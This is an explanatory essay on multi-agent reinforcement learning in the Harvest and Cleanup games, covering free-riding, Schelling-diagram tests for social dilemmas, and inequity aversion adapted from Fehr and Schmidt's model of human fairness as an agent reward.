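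The gap between 0 and 970 shows that agents can discover cleaning when their rewards favour it, but not which of the two problems stopped the selfish agents. A common reward both removes the temptation to free-ride and makes cleaning easier to discover, because the cleaner is rewarded whenever any agent eats an apple. Under individual rewards, the cleaner has to return and eat an apple itself to be rewarded. Selfish agents might never learn to clean, or they might start and then stop as free-riding spreads, and either would end in a return of zero.

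Even with good incentives, agents may not learn that cleaning leads to later harvests. Gallego tested a Q-learner, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of estimated future rewards, and added rewards to encourage cooperation. In Cleanup the group still averaged −0.16 reward per step, because its fees and fines exceeded the value of the apples it ate. Gallego attributes the failure to temporal credit assignment between cleaning and harvesting. The map, the cleaning fee and the algorithm all differ from those in SocialJax, so this is supporting evidence at most.

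### Living off the cleaners

The free-rider problem begins once some agents clean. Gallego's experiments include a group with no cleaners, in which all ten agents followed a fixed program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired a beam. Together they collected only 0.10 apples per step, and the average apple was collected at step 16. They ate the few apples available at the start and then had almost nothing for the rest of the episode. The best programs that a language model wrote for the same game averaged 2.75 apples per step.

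Whether an agent gains by leaving the cleaning to others depends on what happens when it stops cleaning. In the example with 100 river squares and 40 apple spots, suppose the group keeps the waste at 20 squares, so the orchard grows one apple per step. Agents share the apples in proportion to the time they spend in the orchard. If a cleaner stops, nobody takes over, and the cleaner harvests for the rest of the episode.

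The table compares three cases over 1,000 steps. In two of them, one agent can do the cleaning in half its time. In the third, cleaning takes three agents working full time.

| Group | Cleaning required | Each harvester earns | A cleaner earns if it continues | A cleaner earns if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | Half of one agent's time | 667 | 333 | 10 |
| 7 agents | Half of one agent's time | 154 | 77 | 3 |
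| 7 agents | All of three agents' time | 250 | 0 | 12 |

In the two-agent case, the cleaner earns half as much as its partner but far more than it would by stopping. Its partner has no reason to help, since sharing the cleaning equally would reduce the partner's earnings from 667 to 500. Selfish learners could therefore settle into an unfair but stable arrangement, with one cleaner and one harvester. This is a prediction from the payoffs, and agents still have to find the arrangement by trial and error. That should be easier than in a large group, because a lone cleaner in this example can clear the river by itself and has only one rival for the resulting apples.

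With seven agents and the same easy cleaning, a lone selfish cleaner would still earn more by continuing to clean than by stopping. But it now earns only 77, and any of the other six could clean instead. Every agent would prefer to harvest. The cleaner also gets a smaller share of any improvement, and the behaviour of six other learners makes that gain harder to detect.

In the third case, the arrangement breaks down because full-time cleaners earn nothing and can each gain a few apples by leaving for the orchard. When one leaves, the waste reaches its limit after 120 steps and the whole group stops getting apples. The start-up problem is also worse, because one or two cleaners cannot keep pace with new waste. An agent therefore learns little about the value of cleaning unless at least two others are cleaning at the same time. SocialJax resembles this case, since its standard example has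 seven agents and needs at least three cleaners.

The seven agents could take turns, each spending three sevenths of its time at the river. Each would then earn about 143 apples, much more than the 0 or 12 a cleaner earns. But turn-taking makes the effect of a single defector harder to notice. If one agent stops cleaning, the river takes about 280 steps to saturate, and the defector eats more than its share while the apples last. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 280 steps away is worth only about 0.06 of an apple now. With two agents, the river saturates just 40 steps after the cleaner stops, so the agent feels the consequences much sooner.

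Group size therefore matters, but the amount of work that cleaning requires probably matters more. In one Cleanup experiment, Wei and colleagues gave the cleaning beam a 50% chance of failing. In the two-agent example, this would double the cleaning time, so the cleaner would have to clean full time and would earn nothing. The split between cleaner and harvester would no longer be stable. The two agents could still earn 500 each, but only by sharing the cleaning.

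In the Melting Pot version, according to *Clean Up*, each agent can observe how many others cleaned at the current step, and productive agents use this to coordinate so that they don't all clean at once. A selfish agent could use the same information to decide when it can safely leave the work to others.

### Providing and holding back

Hughes and colleagues describe cooperation as abstaining in Harvest and providing in Cleanup, and this difference affects how selfish groups fail. Harvest agents start with a full orchard, and selfish groups still earned a return of 67 on SocialJax's open map. In Cleanup, there may be nothing to eat until agents learn to clean the river, and selfish groups earned a return of zero.

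A cooperative agent in Harvest can stay in the orchard, where it sees both the apples it leaves and the new ones that grow beside them. An agent that cleans in Cleanup works out of reach of the apples and often out of sight. It gives up the apples it could have eaten in the meantime, and other agents may eat the ones it helps to grow before it gets back.

Cleanup is more forgiving than Harvest in other ways. Apple growth depends only on the current state of the river, so a group can recover from complete neglect as soon as enough agents start cleaning. In Harvest, an emptied patch never regrows. Cleanup also tolerates some free-riders, because a few good cleaners can supply everyone, while a single over-harvester can do severe damage on an open Harvest map.

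Punishment also works differently in the two games. A fine in Harvest can discourage the harmful act itself. In Cleanup, it may drive a free-rider out of the orchard, but as Hughes and colleagues note, it does not make cleaning more attractive. The free-rider could wait in a corner instead. Time-outs protect the apples in Harvest but can make matters worse in Cleanup because, according to *Clean Up*, frequent use of the time-out beam can leave too few agents to clean.

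## What makes the two games social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, agents that know how to cooperate still have a reason not to. Selfish agents do badly in both games, but this alone does not show that the games are social dilemmas, since the agents might just be bad at a difficult task. Hughes and colleagues turned the definition into a test that works for any number of players.

### The definition

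The test requires two separate sets of policies, one counted as cooperating and the other as defecting. Each of the N agents follows a policy from one of these sets. If ℓ of them cooperate, R_c(ℓ) is the cooperators' average reward and R_d(ℓ) is the defectors'. A game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets the first two conditions in the table and also the condition for fear, greed or both.

| Condition | 2018 notation | By number of other cooperators | In words |
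|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation pays the group | R_c(N) > R_d(0) | C(N−1) > D(0) | Agents earn more if all cooperate than if all defect |
| Exploitation hurts | R_c(N) > R_c(0) | C(N−1) > C(0) | A cooperator earns more among cooperators than among defectors |
| Fear | R_d(i) > R_c(i) for small i | D(x) > C(x) for small x | Defecting pays more when few others cooperate |
| Greed | R_d(i) > R_c(i) for large i | D(x) > C(x) for large x | Defecting pays more when most others cooperate |

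The 2018 notation is slightly inconsistent. In R_c(N), the number in parentheses is how many agents in the whole group cooperate, but in R_c(0), and in the fear and greed conditions, it has to be how many *other* agents cooperate. Otherwise R_c(0) would be the average reward of cooperators in a group that has none. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by writing C(x) and D(x) for what a cooperator and a defector earn when x of the others cooperate.

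Fear and greed are different reasons to defect. An agent that defects out of fear might cooperate if it could count on the others, but it expects to lose out if it cooperates alone. An agent that defects out of greed does so to take advantage of others who are cooperating.

The definition compares only the two extremes, everyone cooperating and no one cooperating. It does not require each additional cooperator to make the group better off, so Cleanup can qualify even though a group does best when some of its members stay in the orchard.

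A sequential social dilemma is also *intertemporal* if defecting is the best choice in the short term, meaning that for every sufficiently small k, the policy that earns an agent the most reward over the next k steps is a defecting one, whatever the others do. In Harvest, eating the last apple in a patch earns a reward of 1 immediately, while leaving it earns nothing for dozens of steps. Hughes and colleagues draw the short-term payoffs as two flat lines, with the defectors' line above the cooperators' however many others cooperate.

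Cleanup fits this condition less well at the start of an episode, when there are no apples yet. An agent that cleans and an agent that waits in the orchard both earn nothing over the next few steps, so defection has an immediate payoff only once there are apples to eat.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram plots the rewards for cooperating, C(x), and defecting, D(x), as two lines against x, the number of other cooperators. At any x, the higher line shows which choice gives a player more reward.

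With two players, each line has only two points. The table below gives example payoffs for three classic games. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can hunt alone and settle for a hare. In Chicken, also known as the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.

| Game | C(0): cooperates alone | C(1): both cooperate | D(0): both defect | D(1): defects alone | Reason to defect |
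|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Fear and greed |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Fear |
| Chicken | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | Greed |

The lines also show where a group is likely to end up. Agents have a reason to switch to whichever choice, cooperating or defecting, has the higher line. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation therefore falls to zero. Stag Hunt has two stable outcomes, one where both players cooperate and one where neither does. In Chicken, the stable outcome is that exactly one player cooperates.

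Perolat and colleagues point out that Schelling diagrams describe games in which each player's payoff depends only on how many others choose each option. In Harvest and Cleanup, payoffs also depend on where agents stand and when they act, so each point on a line in the diagram averages over many different situations. The method also fits poorly if agents differ in their abilities or rewards.

### Making cooperators and defectors

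Cooperation in these games is a sequence of actions, and researchers cannot work out its rewards on paper. They have to train agents and measure the rewards they receive. Training agents only on their own rewards is not enough to measure cooperation, because it tends to produce only defectors.

Hughes and colleagues solved this by changing the games. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by preventing them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-ride by taking away their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cooperation.

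These restrictions could affect the results. A Harvest agent that cannot pick apples in sparse areas has to leave them even when rivals are about to take them, so it might lose more than a cooperator that could adapt. A Cleanup agent that cannot clean is a more extreme free-rider than a selfish agent that would clean if nobody else did.

In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed the training reward. They took cooperators from groups trained on a common reward and defectors from groups trained on individual rewards, then mixed the two types in different proportions and averaged the rewards over 30 episodes.

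*OpenSocialJax* uses language models instead. Its two games, OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, add hidden rules that agents have to discover, such as which tools remove which kind of waste. For the Schelling diagrams, all five agents were copies of GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model. Some were prompted to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score.

### What the diagrams show

| Study | Agents | Harvest | Cleanup |
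|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | A social dilemma | A social dilemma |
| SocialJax | 7 | Fear | Greed; apples need at least three cooperators |
| *OpenSocialJax* | 5 | Fear and greed | Greed |

In SocialJax, all three Harvest maps resemble Stag Hunt. An agent does better by defecting if some of the others defect, but better by cooperating if all the others cooperate. On the open map, where a single defector does severe damage, the cooperators tend to continue to limit their harvesting even when there is a defector, which leaves the defector more apples.

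In Cleanup, by contrast, an agent earns more by staying in the orchard if enough others clean. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) also finds greed in Cleanup, because a defector earns more than a cooperator when three others cooperate.

Hughes and colleagues conclude from their diagrams that both games are social dilemmas, but do not say whether the cause is fear or greed. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which reprints the diagrams, adds that in both games even exploited cooperators earn more than agents in a group where everyone defects. If that includes an agent cooperating alone, then there is no fear in the 2018 version of Harvest when nobody else cooperates, unlike in the SocialJax version.

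The studies agree that both games are social dilemmas, and the three that identify a cause in Cleanup all find greed. They disagree about the cause in Harvest. Regrowth rates, group sizes and policies all differ between the studies, so the diagrams alone cannot show why they disagree.

### Does the verdict depend on the policies?

Formally, the 2018 definition applies to a game together with two sets of policies, so the same game could count as a social dilemma with one pair of sets but not with another.

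Take the plus-shaped Harvest patch described earlier, with the 2018 regrowth chances. Five agents share it, three apples are standing and 500 steps remain. Four of the agents hold back, picking an apple only when more than three are standing. The fifth can choose between three policies:

- **Hold back** like the others, which keeps the patch growing at 0.1 apples per step.
- **Strip** the patch by eating all three apples at once.
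- **Skim** it by taking one apple immediately and then every new apple as it grows, so that two are always left. The patch then grows 0.06 apples per step, and the other four never see a fourth apple to pick.

| Fifth agent's policy | Its apples | Its apples, discounted at 0.99 | Whole group's apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| Strip | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skim | 31 | 7 | 31 |

These figures are illustrative and ignore the apples left at the end. With the same game and the same cooperators, whether there is greed depends on what "defecting" means. If it means stripping the patch, the fifth agent loses by defecting when everyone else cooperates, so there is no greed. If it means skimming, the agent triples its harvest, and greed is obvious.

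Over a whole episode, an agent earns less by stripping the patch than by holding back, but it earns more once later apples are discounted. A diagram of total rewards can therefore leave out a temptation that affects how agents learn.

Perolat and colleagues found similar effects in their 2017 experiments. They drew diagrams for several pairs of policies, including fast and slow agents, agents with large and small neural networks, and agents that did or did not use the time-out beam. The results depended on both the policies and the stage of training. After 500 episodes, each additional agent that did not use the beam reduced the others' returns, even though leaving it alone might sound cooperative. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents had stopped using the beam, another one doing so helped the agents that still used it and hurt those that did not.

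Any cut-off between cooperating and defecting also involves judgement. For example, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) counts people playing Cleanup as cooperators if their contribution is at least 76.

Researchers arguably cannot get the result they want just by choosing convenient labels, because the cooperating policies must make the whole group better off and agents must still have a reason to abandon them. In Cleanup, researchers found greed using different methods of producing the policies. SocialJax's defectors are also a sensible choice, because selfish training produced them. But they learned in groups of other selfish agents, and a selfish agent trained among cooperators might learn to take a few extra apples instead of stripping a patch bare.

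The policies may also explain why *OpenSocialJax* finds greed in Harvest and SocialJax does not. SocialJax's cooperators learned to hold back over many episodes of training. The language models were only told to care about the group, which does not guarantee that they can manage an orchard well. In the main experiments, which did not assign these roles, teams of GPT-6-Luna agents stripped the orchard early in every trial. If the cooperators in the diagram were similarly unskilled, they would have given up apples without getting much regrowth.

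Saying that Harvest contains a social dilemma between particular ways of playing is therefore safer than assigning it a single type. The names of classic games are also unreliable labels. For example, Guo and colleagues classify another SocialJax game, Coop Mining, as a Stag Hunt, but their diagram for it mainly shows greed.

### Is Cleanup a game of Chicken?

In Cleanup, an agent risks little by cooperating alone, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is often used as the standard model of free-riding. Nobody eats if nobody cleans, so a lone cleaner gives up nothing. In the *OpenSocialJax* diagram, an agent cooperating alone earned more than an agent in a group where everyone defected. This resembles Chicken, where doing the work alone is better than nobody doing it. However, the diagram's result does not show that one cleaner is enough, because the prompt allowed the selfish agents to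 clean as well.

*Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) describes a snowdrift game for more than two players in which an agent should cooperate if nobody else does, and defect otherwise. Cleanup in SocialJax adds a threshold to this pattern. Suppose seven agents need three cleaners, a free-rider earns 10 when the river is clean enough, and a cleaner earns 6 because it spends less time in the orchard:

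| Other agents cleaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings if it cleans | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Earnings if it free-rides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With exactly three cleaners, no agent gains by switching roles. A cleaner's payoff would fall from 6 to 0 if it stopped, and a free-rider's would fall from 10 to 6 if it started cleaning. As in Chicken, the difficulty is deciding which agents clean.

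When no one else is cleaning, an agent earns zero whether or not it cleans, so it has no incentive either way. In Chicken without a threshold, an agent gains by cooperating when no one else does, so a selfish group should reach at least some cooperation. The threshold helps explain why SocialJax's selfish agents can end up with a return of zero even though the diagram shows greed and not fear.

The Prisoner's Dilemma comparison becomes accurate when cleaning carries a direct penalty. In Gallego's version, an agent loses 1 point of reward each time it uses the cleaning beam. A lone cleaner that fails to produce any apples then ends up below zero, while a free-rider stays at zero, so agents again have a reason to defect out of fear. In versions where cleaning carries no penalty, Chicken with a threshold is the better description.

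### Would restraint in Harvest last?

If Harvest is mainly a problem of fear, a group in which everyone holds back should be stable. SocialJax's diagrams partly support this, because an agent earns less by switching to the selfish policy when all the others cooperate. But the diagrams cover only that one alternative. As the skimming example shows, restraint could be stable against an agent that strips patches but not against one that takes slightly more than its share.

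Restraint could also break down by accident. Suppose each of seven cooperators has a 5% chance of playing an episode selfishly, perhaps because it is still exploring. Each agent then faces at least one selfish partner in about 26% of episodes, since 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26. On the open map, a single defector can do severe damage, so even if lapses are rare, the others could learn that holding back does not increase their reward.

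In *OpenSocialJax*, teams of five copies of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, kept the orchard alive longer than any other team and did best in the second of five trials. From the third trial on, almost all the agents wrote in their notes that saving apples was pointless because the others would take them, and the orchard ran out of apples sooner. This looks like fear, but the trials don't cleanly test whether restraint lasts, because these teams never kept the orchard going for a whole trial.

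The group-size experiment by Willis and colleagues comes closer, because their agents kept learning after they had begun to harvest sustainably. But larger groups also put more pressure on the orchard, so the collapse with five or more agents does not prove that agents gained by defecting from a fully cooperative group. The experiment does suggest that restraint can last in a small group, but that starting out with sustainable harvesting is not enough to maintain it in a large one.

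## Inequity aversion: from a model of human fairness to a reward signal

Agents rewarded only for the apples they collect themselves have little incentive to hold back in Harvest or to clean in Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues kept the rules of both games but added an intrinsic reward, which is computed inside the agent and added to the reward from the game. This term is negative when the agent's recent rewards differ from those of the others. The idea, called inequity aversion, comes from behavioural economics, where it was a theory about people.

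### A formula for envy and guilt

The standard version appears in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. They assume that some people are selfish, while others lose utility from any gap between their own payoff and someone else's. If n players receive payoffs x₁ to xₙ, the utility of player i is:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n−1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n−1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

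Both sums run over all other players j. The α term counts only players who have more than player i and measures disadvantageous inequity aversion, informally called envy. The β term counts only players who have less and measures advantageous inequity aversion, informally called guilt. Dividing by n−1 turns each sum into an average, so a larger group does not automatically produce more envy or guilt.

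Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β below 1. In a two-player game, a player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, that player would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

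Suppose five players earn 10, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and all have α = 5 and β = 0.05, the weights that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. The leader is 6 ahead of every other player, so it loses 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 and has a utility of 9.7. Each of the others is 6 behind one player and level with three, an average gap of 1.5, so it loses 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 and has a utility of −3.5.

In the same example, envy can make punishment worthwhile. Suppose one of the four uses the fine from Harvest, giving up 1 to take 50 from the leader. A selfish player would just be 1 worse off. The envious player now has 3, which is 1 less than three of the others and 43 more than the former leader, and its utility rises from −3.5 to about −1.3. If someone else imposed the fine instead, its utility would rise to about 3.4. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and envious players can free-ride on it.

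Guilt has much less effect at these weights. If the leader gave one unit to one of the others, its utility would fall from 9.7 to about 8.8. In a group of five, such a gift raises the giver's utility only if β is above 0.8.

### The experiments behind the model

Fehr and Schmidt wanted a single explanation for why people seem fair in some experiments and ruthless in others. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, but in the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, responders often rejected low offers. In those studies, 71% of proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the sum, and fewer than 4% offered less than 20%.

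The formula explains these rejections. A responder who accepts a share s below one half gets utility s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting gives zero. The responder therefore rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is one third for α = 1 and four ninths for α = 4, so even a selfish proposer has a reason to make a decent offer.

People behave very differently when nine proposers compete to make a deal with one responder. In experiments in four countries, the responder ended up with the whole sum after five or six rounds. According to the model, even strongly inequity-averse proposers will outbid one another. No proposer alone can prevent an unequal result, so each tries to be the one who gains from it.

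Public goods experiments are closest to Harvest and Cleanup. In a typical version, four people each decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. Every unit contributed pays 0.4 units to each member, so the group receives 1.6 units but the contributor gets back only 0.4. In the final round of such experiments, 73% of participants contributed nothing. When participants could pay to punish one another, roughly 80% contributed everything.

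In the model, someone whose β is below 0.6 never contributes to this pot without the threat of punishment. Envy makes cooperation even harder, because a contributor who hates earning less than others will stop contributing if they free-ride. Once punishment is available, envy helps, since the same person will pay to reduce a free-rider's earnings. One sufficiently envious contributor can be enough to keep a group of selfish people contributing. The effect of envy therefore depends on whether players can punish each other, which also matters in Harvest and Cleanup.

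The model does less well in the dictator game, where one person divides the money and the other has no say. Because the formula is linear, it predicts that the dictator gives either half or nothing. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in which 60% of dictators gave something in between, and they suggest fixing the model by letting guilt grow faster than the dictator's lead.

### What the critics dispute

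Some economists doubt that people care about equality as such. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences With Simple Tests*, found that participants cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst-off, than about reducing the differences between them.

These motives are easy to confuse. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) gives an example in which the second of three people chooses between payoffs of 9, 8, 4 and payoffs of 8, 8, 8. Choosing the equal split could reflect a dislike of inequality, a wish to raise the group's total, or a wish to help the poorest person. A third option of 11, 10, 9 separates the motives because it pays everyone more but is slightly unequal. An agent with α = 5 and β = 0.05 would choose the equal split over it, because its utility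 would be about 7.5 instead of 8.

Most people in Engelmann and Strobel's experiments did not behave like that agent. In what they call envy games, the chooser could reduce inequality only by making both of the other people poorer. When the chooser's own payoff was the same in every option, 70% picked the option that was best for the others. In two further versions, the more equal option also paid the chooser more, so the Fehr–Schmidt model predicts that everyone will take it, but only one in six did.

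The participants were students in introductory economics courses. In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004) argue that such students have chosen a subject that teaches them to value efficiency, and they found a much weaker preference for efficiency among non-economists. This limits how far the 2004 result generalizes, but it does not restore inequality aversion as the main explanation, because Fehr and colleagues attribute the result only partly to the choice of participants.

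A separate and more heated dispute concerns how Fehr and Schmidt chose the weights. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the research on inequity aversion as a case study in why the field should tighten its standards. One of their complaints is that Fehr and Schmidt changed the mix of preferences in the population when they turned to new data:

| Share of people | 1999 paper | Three later papers on contracts |
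|---|---|---|
| Selfish (α = 0, β = 0) | 30% | 60% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 30% | – |
| α = 1, β = 0.6 | 30% | – |
| α = 2, β = 0.6 | – | 40% |
| α = 4, β = 0.6 | 10% | – |

Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, reply that they used the same simplified mix in all three later papers because working with four types made the mathematics very tedious. They add that they never claimed the ultimatum data implied one particular mix, and that their 1999 comparison across games was "admittedly rather crude". Eckel and Gintis (2010) also defend the model, citing many other experiments. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked maintain that the data do not support the claims made for the theory, and say that neither Fehr and Schmidt nor Eckel and Gintis dispute their facts.

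The critics have the stronger case on numerical fit. If many mixes of preferences are consistent with behavior in the ultimatum game, then finding one that also roughly matches behavior in other games is weak evidence for the model. Their objection is much weaker against the model's qualitative results, such as the finding that punishment changes the effect of envy.

Hughes and colleagues need the formula to train agents that cooperate, whether or not it describes people accurately. Success in Harvest or Cleanup is therefore not evidence for the theory of human fairness. The complaint about fitting also applies to the agents, since the researchers tried a range of values for α and β and kept those that worked best.

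### From one decision to a thousand steps

The 1999 formula compares final payoffs, but agents in Harvest and Cleanup collect rewards at different steps. Suppose two agents take turns eating apples. Whenever one eats, it gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, so applying the formula at each step gives the same inequality as if one agent were taking every apple. An agent would receive the same guilt penalty for each apple whether its partner had just eaten fifty apples or none.

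Comparing totals at the end of the episode would avoid this problem, but the agent would then receive a single penalty after 1,000 steps, which would not solve temporal credit assignment.

Hughes and colleagues compare recent earnings instead. Each agent j has a smoothed reward eⱼ, a running total that fades with time:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ is a number that the researchers choose. If γλ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the total when the agent eats it, 0.9 one step later and about 0.48 after seven steps. The agent then learns from the following reward instead of from apples and fines alone:

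uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − αᵢ/(N−1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − βᵢ/(N−1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The 2018 paper misprints the last term of this equation. Both smoothed rewards are labelled j, so the term omits agent i's own reward. The version above corrects this to eᵢ − eⱼ, following the 1999 formula. The paper's theoretical supplement also swaps α and β, using α for aversion to being ahead and β for aversion to being behind.

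The next table shows a five-step example with two agents, both with α = 5, β = 0.05 and γλ = 0.9. Agent A eats an apple at each of the first two steps, and agent B eats one at each of the last two.

| Step | Who eats | A's smoothed reward | B's smoothed reward | A learns from | B learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 | −5.00 |
| 2 | A | 1.90 | 0 | 0.91 | −9.50 |
| 3 | Nobody | 1.71 | 0 | −0.09 | −8.55 |
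| 4 | B | 1.54 | 1.00 | −0.03 | −1.70 |
| 5 | B | 1.39 | 1.90 | −2.57 | 0.97 |

At step 3, neither agent eats, but both still get a negative reward because A's recent lead has not yet faded. By step 5, each agent has eaten two apples, but A is now the envious one because B ate more recently and so has a higher smoothed reward. The agents are therefore averse to gaps in recent earnings, which can differ considerably from gaps over the whole episode.

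Smoothing also changes the effect of the weights. In the 1999 formula, β = 0.05 represents very mild guilt, far below the 0.25 and 0.6 that Fehr and Schmidt used for people who feel any. But the 2018 agents incur the penalty again at every step until the lead fades. With γλ = 0.9, an agent that eats one apple while the others eat nothing is penalized 0.05, then 0.045, then 0.0405 and so on. Without discounting, these penalties add up to 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, or half the value of the apple. If γλ were 0.95, they would add up to 1 and cancel the apple's value. A weight that looks negligible next to the human estimates can therefore have a strong effect, depending on λ.

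Hughes and colleagues expect the new reward to help mainly by giving agents earlier feedback, and they call it an "early warning system". An agent that over-harvests or free-rides gets ahead of the others almost immediately, long before the orchard collapses or the river fills with waste. Guilt therefore penalizes the agent at about the time it defects, and envy gives the others a reason to fine it at the same moment.

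### What the agents are told

Unlike ordinary independent learners, the inequity-averse agents observe every other agent's smoothed reward at every step, even when they are far apart. An agent at the river, for example, receives the harvesters' smoothed rewards even though it can't see the orchard.

Learning agents have to observe what everyone earns because they start without knowing the rules. People in laboratory experiments don't need to because, as Fehr and Schmidt point out, participants who know the rules can work out what each choice would earn everyone.

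This assumption is demanding outside a simulation because agents would have to report their rewards honestly and on a common scale. Hughes and colleagues argue against training agents on the group's total reward, partly because privacy might make the total unavailable. But their own method requires even more private information, since it uses each agent's individual rewards.

Hughes and colleagues also set α, β and λ by hand and decide how many agents in a group are inequity-averse, so the agents do not learn any of these values from experience. They list the make-up of the group as an extra setting to choose appropriately, particularly in games where some players naturally earn more than others. They also acknowledge that the agents respond to outcomes instead of predictions, a known weakness in games with a lot of chance.

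### Checking the agents against the dictator game

Hughes and colleagues built three small games to find out whether the modified reward produces the kind of behaviour that the human model describes. In each game, two agents sit in separate rooms and eat apples, and one of them can press a button that affects the other:

| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does |
|---|---|---|
| Dictate | All in the left room | The left agent sends all its uneaten apples to the right room |
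| Give | Twice as many in the left room | The left agent adds apples to the right room and keeps its own |
| Take | Twice as many in the left room | The right agent removes all the uneaten apples from the left room |

A selfish agent gains nothing from the button in any of the games, and the ordinary A3C agents behaved accordingly. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often in Give and Dictate, although in Dictate it could only reduce their own harvest. Agents averse to being behind pressed it in Take, where it only destroyed their neighbour's apples.

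In human dictator games, most people give away between 10% and 50% of the money. The agents also give, but the researchers do not compare the amounts. We would expect an agent that loses reward for being ahead to learn to reduce its lead, so the result mainly confirms that the smoothed reward works as intended and that agents can learn from it. It provides little evidence about whether people share for the same reason.

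Inequity aversion differs from kindness. In the Take game, the agent makes its neighbour poorer without making anyone richer.

### How inequity aversion differs from other motives

Several other motives can also lead agents to cooperate, and they often recommend the same action. The following choice separates them. One agent decides how many apples it and a partner receive:

| Option | Chooser | Partner | Total | Who prefers it |
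|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 8 | An inequity-averse agent with α = 5 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 18 | A selfish agent |
| C | 5 | 14 | 19 | An agent that wants the largest group total |
| D | 1 | 15 | 16 | A fully altruistic agent, which counts only the partner's reward |

The inequity-averse agent picks the worst option for the group. Option B would give it two more apples and its partner eight more, but the penalty for being six apples behind is 30, which would bring its utility to −24. The agent would prefer A to B with any α above one third.

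Altruism and concern for the group total both give positive weight to what the partner receives, as do the prosocial rewards used in other experiments. Altruism therefore cannot explain why people reject low offers in the ultimatum game, since rejecting an offer hurts both players. Under inequity aversion, that weight depends on who is ahead. When the partner gains, an agent with more than its partner benefits slightly, while an agent with less is worse off.

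Reciprocity depends on what the partner has done, so it does not correspond to any row of the table. *Why social preferences matter* describes it as a response to friendly or hostile actions, even when the responder can expect no material gain. A reciprocal agent might choose C for a partner that had cleaned the river and A for one that had never helped. Charness and Rabin found this pattern in people, who became less willing to make sacrifices for others who were unwilling to do the same.

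Fehr and Schmidt discuss an ultimatum game experiment in which some responders rejected unequal offers even when a random device had produced them, so they disliked the inequality itself. Responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen the offer, so intentions mattered too. The smoothed rewards in Harvest and Cleanup contain no information about intentions. An agent averse to being behind therefore has the same reason to fine a rival that got ahead by stripping a patch as one that got ahead by harvesting carefully in a richer part of the orchard.

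## Aversion to being ahead and aversion to being behind: what each achieves

In the 2018 experiments, agents averse to being ahead cooperated well in Cleanup but did only slightly better than selfish agents in Harvest. Agents averse to being behind protected the apples in Harvest and made no useful difference in Cleanup.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five A3C agents. Each agent learned from 24 copies of itself playing in parallel, each in a separate copy of the game. The researchers tested guilt and envy separately and varied how many of the five agents had the aversion. Agents without it, including all five in the baseline runs, learned only from apples and fines.

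| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** (best weight β = 0.05) | Large gain, if most of the group is guilty | Small gain, with all five agents guilty |
| **Envy** (best weight α = 5) | No gain | Large gain, even with one envious agent, but fines are costly |

The 2018 paper shows these results as learning curves, so any number read from them is approximate. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists group scores for inequity aversion of about 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, without separating guilt from envy. Its own selfish A3C agents scored 89 and 485. The inequity-averse agents therefore scored roughly three times as much in Cleanup and about 50% more in Harvest, but these ratios are rough because different teams trained and tuned the two sets of agents.

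In Harvest, both teams left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. These runs give misleadingly high group totals, because four harvesters put less pressure on the orchard than five. Leaving them out is sensible, but the Harvest results therefore describe only groups in which every agent learned to collect apples.

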